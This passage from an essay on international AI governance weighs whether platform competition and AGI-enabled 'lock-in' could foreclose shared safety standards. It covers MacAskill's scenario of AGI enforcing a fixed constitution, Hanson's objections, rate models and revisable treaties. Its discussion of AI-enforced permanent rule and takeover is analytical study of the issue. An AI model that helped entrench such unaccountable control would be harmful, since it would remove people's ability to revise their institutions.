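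A trained model is even harder to control, because it can run on a few chips and its parameters fit on an ordinary disk. Its developer could delete it, but nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that no copy remains.

Competition between platforms could make a later agreement harder to monitor. A few factories now make nearly all advanced AI chips, and Barnett wants governments to keep it that way so that inspectors have few places to watch. A separate Chinese supply chain gives them more. But tight blocs could also help. Barnett thinks an agreement could start with the United States and China, each of which would bring in its allies, and that this gets harder as other countries become less attached to either.

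Barnett acknowledges that monitoring every large training run matters less for rules based on legal liability or company reports. Governments that could no longer enforce a worldwide limit on training could still agree to report accidents to each other. So it may become too late to agree on the most demanding standards, but not on modest ones.

Nobody knows where the points of no return are. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, since a clear signal may come only after they have passed such a point. This argument is reasonable for cheap precautions such as tracking chips, but weaker for expensive ones, because the deadline could also be decades away.

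### Institutions that don't wear out

Some researchers think advanced AI could prevent later revision much more thoroughly. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions built on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. AGI is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.

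"Lock-in" here has a broader meaning than it does in economics. A feature of society is locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before that moment and is much less uncertain afterwards. This definition doesn't require anyone to face a switching cost, or even to want to leave.

Human institutions drift, partly because their members die and their successors read the rules differently. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), retells the argument that AGI could prevent this:

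1. A dominant government or alliance writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it.
2. It gives that AGI control of the country, or builds military and police AIs that obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy it.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions haven't drifted, as if Americans could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret their constitution.

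MacAskill adds other ways change could slow down. Leaders might stop ageing, or design new generations, human or digital, to share their values. People might edit their own beliefs so that no evidence could change them. Rulers would also face fewer shocks if nothing important were left to invent, no rival power remained, or weapons favoured defence so strongly that nobody could conquer anyone else.

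The point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent rule exists. MacAskill imagines a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, and uses the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

This requires each step to be safer than the last. If every step carries a 10 per cent risk of failure, for example, the government has a 48 per cent chance of surviving seven steps, or 1,270 years, and will eventually fail. If the risk instead starts at 10 per cent and halves at each step, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never failing. This difference matters much less to a regulator than to a philosopher concerned with the very long run, because 1,270 years is effectively permanent for a regulator's purposes.

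In MacAskill's personal judgement, about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be (strictly, its expected variance) will disappear this century, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. For AGI to lock in an arrangement, developers must build it and make it keep the goal they intended, and some government or coalition must be strong enough and willing to protect the arrangement.

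The timing of platform lock-in matters because if the United States and China each handed enforcement to AI while their safety rules still conflicted, a disagreement that might have lasted ten years could last indefinitely. AI enforcement could also preserve an agreement. MacAskill thinks two countries could have AGI enforce a treaty between them, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AIs obeyed it. That would remove the fear that the next president will tear up the treaty.

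### Would it really last?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of this argument from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He points out that companies, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values change. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots" as the systems around it change. Immortality therefore doesn't guarantee stable values, nor would stable values give anyone control of the world. Hanson thinks only a very sudden leap in one AI's abilities could give it that control, and he doubts there will be one.

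Reloading the original AGI partly answers the point about drift, because a stored copy won't change and later versions can be compared with it. But the copy would have to apply its constitution to a world it had never seen, and a faithful copy can still give a bad or ambiguous answer. The objection about sudden leaps is harder to judge. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, can't rule out that progress will keep accelerating as AI speeds up AI research. But they call sustained growth of the most explosive kind a strong assumption, because shortages and other frictions usually slow such growth.

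The same study predicts that suppliers of routine AI work will become interchangeable as costs fall. If costs fall fourfold each year, which the researchers consider conservative, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 in six years. Cheap, interchangeable AI would make it easier for the Malaysian ministry to change supplier, which could loosen lock-in. But it would also let many more people afford AI capabilities that are dangerous today, which could shorten the time available for agreement.

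Jedlička doubts that societies would drift passively into any such end state. Scenarios of gradual decline mostly include feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who fight back, as English textile workers did by breaking machines in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood writers did by striking over AI in 2023. He expects AI's course to branch and sometimes reverse. That is a good reason to distrust forecasts of steady change, but resistance can fail, as it did for the textile workers. Jedlička also doesn't expect reversals to produce a common standard, since he considers full global standardisation unlikely.

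Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, named lock-in as a weak point of his own argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He was relying partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote the fuller *AGI and Lock-in*. That work makes it more credible that lock-in is technically possible, but we can still only guess whether and when anyone would get the chance to bring it about.

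### Which comes first?

A temporary lock-in does permanent harm only if closure arrives before convergence. Suppose that governments converge on a shared standard at a rate of h a year, and that closure arrives at a rate of k a year. If the two are independent and the rates never change, the chance that convergence comes first is its share of the total rate:

P = h / (h + k)

With h = 0.10 and k = 0.05, convergence would take 10 years on average if nothing interrupted it, and closure would take 20. The probability that convergence comes first is 0.10 / 0.15, or two thirds. If lock-in halves h to 0.05, that probability falls to one half. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured either rate.

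| Closure rate (k) | Convergence first, h = 0.10 | Convergence first, h = 0.05 | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 91% | 83% | 8 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| 0.20 | 33% | 20% | 13 |

In the top row, closure can't happen, so lock-in only delays convergence. Halving h doubles the average wait from 10 years to 20, but convergence still comes in the end. The claim that lock-in will foreclose shared standards therefore requires evidence about k as well as h, and evidence about switching costs concerns only h.

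Halving h lowers the chance of agreement by at most about 17 percentage points, whatever the value of k. When k is low, governments still have plenty of time to agree, and when it is high, they would probably have failed anyway. A more severe lock-in could do much more damage. If it cut h to a tenth of its original value, the chance in the third row would fall from 67 per cent to 17.

Lock-in may also work as a fixed delay, during which governments can't converge at all. The chance that convergence comes first is then e^(−k × d) × h / (h + k), where d is the delay in years. Customers replace model versions within weeks, while chips last about five years. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* came into force about a decade after Chernobyl. With h = 0.10 once the delay is over, delays of those lengths give:

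| Cause of delay | Length | Convergence first, k = 0.05 | Convergence first, k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67% | 33% |
| Moving to a new model | 12 weeks | 66% | 32% |
| Waiting to replace chips | 5 years | 52% | 12% |
| Negotiating at the pace of the nuclear convention | 10 years | 40% | 5% |

Changing models adds little delay, and waiting for chips adds a good deal more. But the longest delay is diplomatic, and governments would face it even if they all used the same platform. The delays can also overlap. If diplomats need ten years to negotiate a standard, a ministry can replace its chips in the meantime without lengthening the wait.

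### What the two rates leave out

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, that history shows major changes to international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A serious AI accident would probably raise h in the same way.

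A crisis could also raise k. A frightened government might take over its leading AI developer and race its rivals to build military systems. If an accident tripled both rates, the chance of convergence coming first would stay at two thirds, but the average time until either outcome would fall from 6.7 years to 2.2. If it tripled h and multiplied k by six, the chance would drop to one half. A crisis therefore helps only if it speeds up agreement by a larger factor than it speeds up the race. Governments can improve those odds by drafting an agreement before they need it.

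The rates probably won't be constant either. The risk of closure may be very low now and rise as AI improves. If closure were impossible for the first five years and k were 0.05 after that, the chance of convergence coming first would be about 80 per cent instead of 67. On that assumption, the next few years are unusually valuable, and losing them to delay does more harm than it seems to at the time.

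Convergence is also permanent in the model, but real governments can abandon a standard, as the United States abandoned its reporting requirement. They then have to start again with less time left.

### The danger of agreeing too soon

Although speed seems to be an advantage, governments that act quickly can agree on the wrong thing. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described the dilemma that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, 2025). By the time people see the need, the technology is part of daily life and change is slow and expensive. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs this with the "pacing problem", the tendency of legal institutions to fall behind the technology they regulate.

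The dilemma applies to rules as well as to technologies. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act dates from 1984, when few people had a computer at home. Chesterman notes that, read literally, it made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by jail. The Supreme Court didn't narrow the law substantially until 2021.

A worldwide AI standard could go wrong in the same way and be as hard to replace as IPv4. If governments had settled on training compute as their only measure of danger, they would already have to renegotiate, because that measure misses some leading models.

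Rival regimes make it possible to compare tests. If three governments all use the same test, and it has an even chance of detecting some new danger, there is a 50 per cent chance that they all miss it. If they use three such tests that fail independently, that chance falls to 12.5 per cent (0.5^3). Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, also sees room for experiment and learning in a fragmented system. Chesterman calls this a rather "glass-half full" view, given how weak international law is.

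The benefit depends on governments sharing what they find. If China's testers discover a fault and keep it secret, Europe doesn't benefit from China using a different test. So the argument counts against requiring everyone to use the same test, but it supports an agreement to test models and exchange the results.

Governments that wait for better information may find that a measure no longer works. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. Some agreements are also possible only while the outcome is unknown. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) gives the example of insurance, which nobody will sell for a house that has already been struck by lightning.

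The same could be true of limits on AI. Suppose the winner of a race for advanced AI would gain 10 and the loser nothing, while an agreement would give each side 6. If both sides think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 5 from the race and prefers the agreement. Once one side is sure it will win, it has no reason to sign.

### Standards that expect to be wrong

Collingridge thought his dilemma could be overcome, and he favoured rules that adapt to new evidence. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) similarly recommends keeping regulation flexible enough to change as people learn more about a technology. For a shared AI standard, this would mean agreeing on minimum requirements now and stating in the standard when and how governments will revise them.

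A rough calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that a standard adopted today has a 60 per cent chance of using a good test, and that three years of research would raise this to 90 per cent. Suppose also that governments could agree just as easily in three years, as long as closure hadn't come first. The chance of ending up with a good test is then:

| Choice | k = 0.05 | k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
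| Adopt now, with no revision | 60% | 60% |
| Wait three years | 77% | 49% |
| Adopt now, and repair half of the bad tests in time | 80% | 80% |

Without revision, waiting is better than acting now only when closure is unlikely (k below about 0.135). Governments don't know k, so they can't tell which choice is better. A revision rule that works half the time makes acting now the better choice in both columns, though the figure for k = 0.20 is optimistic because there would be less time for repairs.

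The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how such a rule can work. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history and an example of swift action. It came into force in January 1989, less than four years after scientists reported the ozone hole. At first it required countries to halve their use of the main chemicals. But it also required an expert review at least every four years, and let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, without a new round of ratification. In 1990 governments replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996.

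For AI, an annual review of the tests makes more sense, because reviews every three or four years would miss several generations of models. Separating the duties from the tests would also help. A duty to test powerful models before release could stay in the treaty for decades, while the tests themselves would be listed in a technical annex that experts can amend.

A stricter approach is a sunset clause, under which a rule expires unless governments renew it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Oxford Martin Commission for Future Generations recommended such clauses for the charters of international institutions. Sunset clauses keep obsolete rules from staying in force by default, but they also give governments a regular chance to abandon their commitments. They therefore suit an individual test better than the whole agreement.

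Someone needs the power to make revisions, but Hanson warns that a central body strong enough to prevent lock-in could itself cause it. MacAskill calls this problem the "lock-in paradox", since society may have to lock in some institutions to keep everything else open. A committee that can change a test but can't expand its own powers would carry less of this risk than a world regulator.

The Malaysian ministry could use the same approach. It could require Huawei or Google to pass whichever version of the test is current, rather than a particular one, and specify in the contract who pays when the test changes. The supplier would probably charge more for accepting an unknown future requirement, but the ministry wouldn't have to reopen the contract every time evaluators revised the test.
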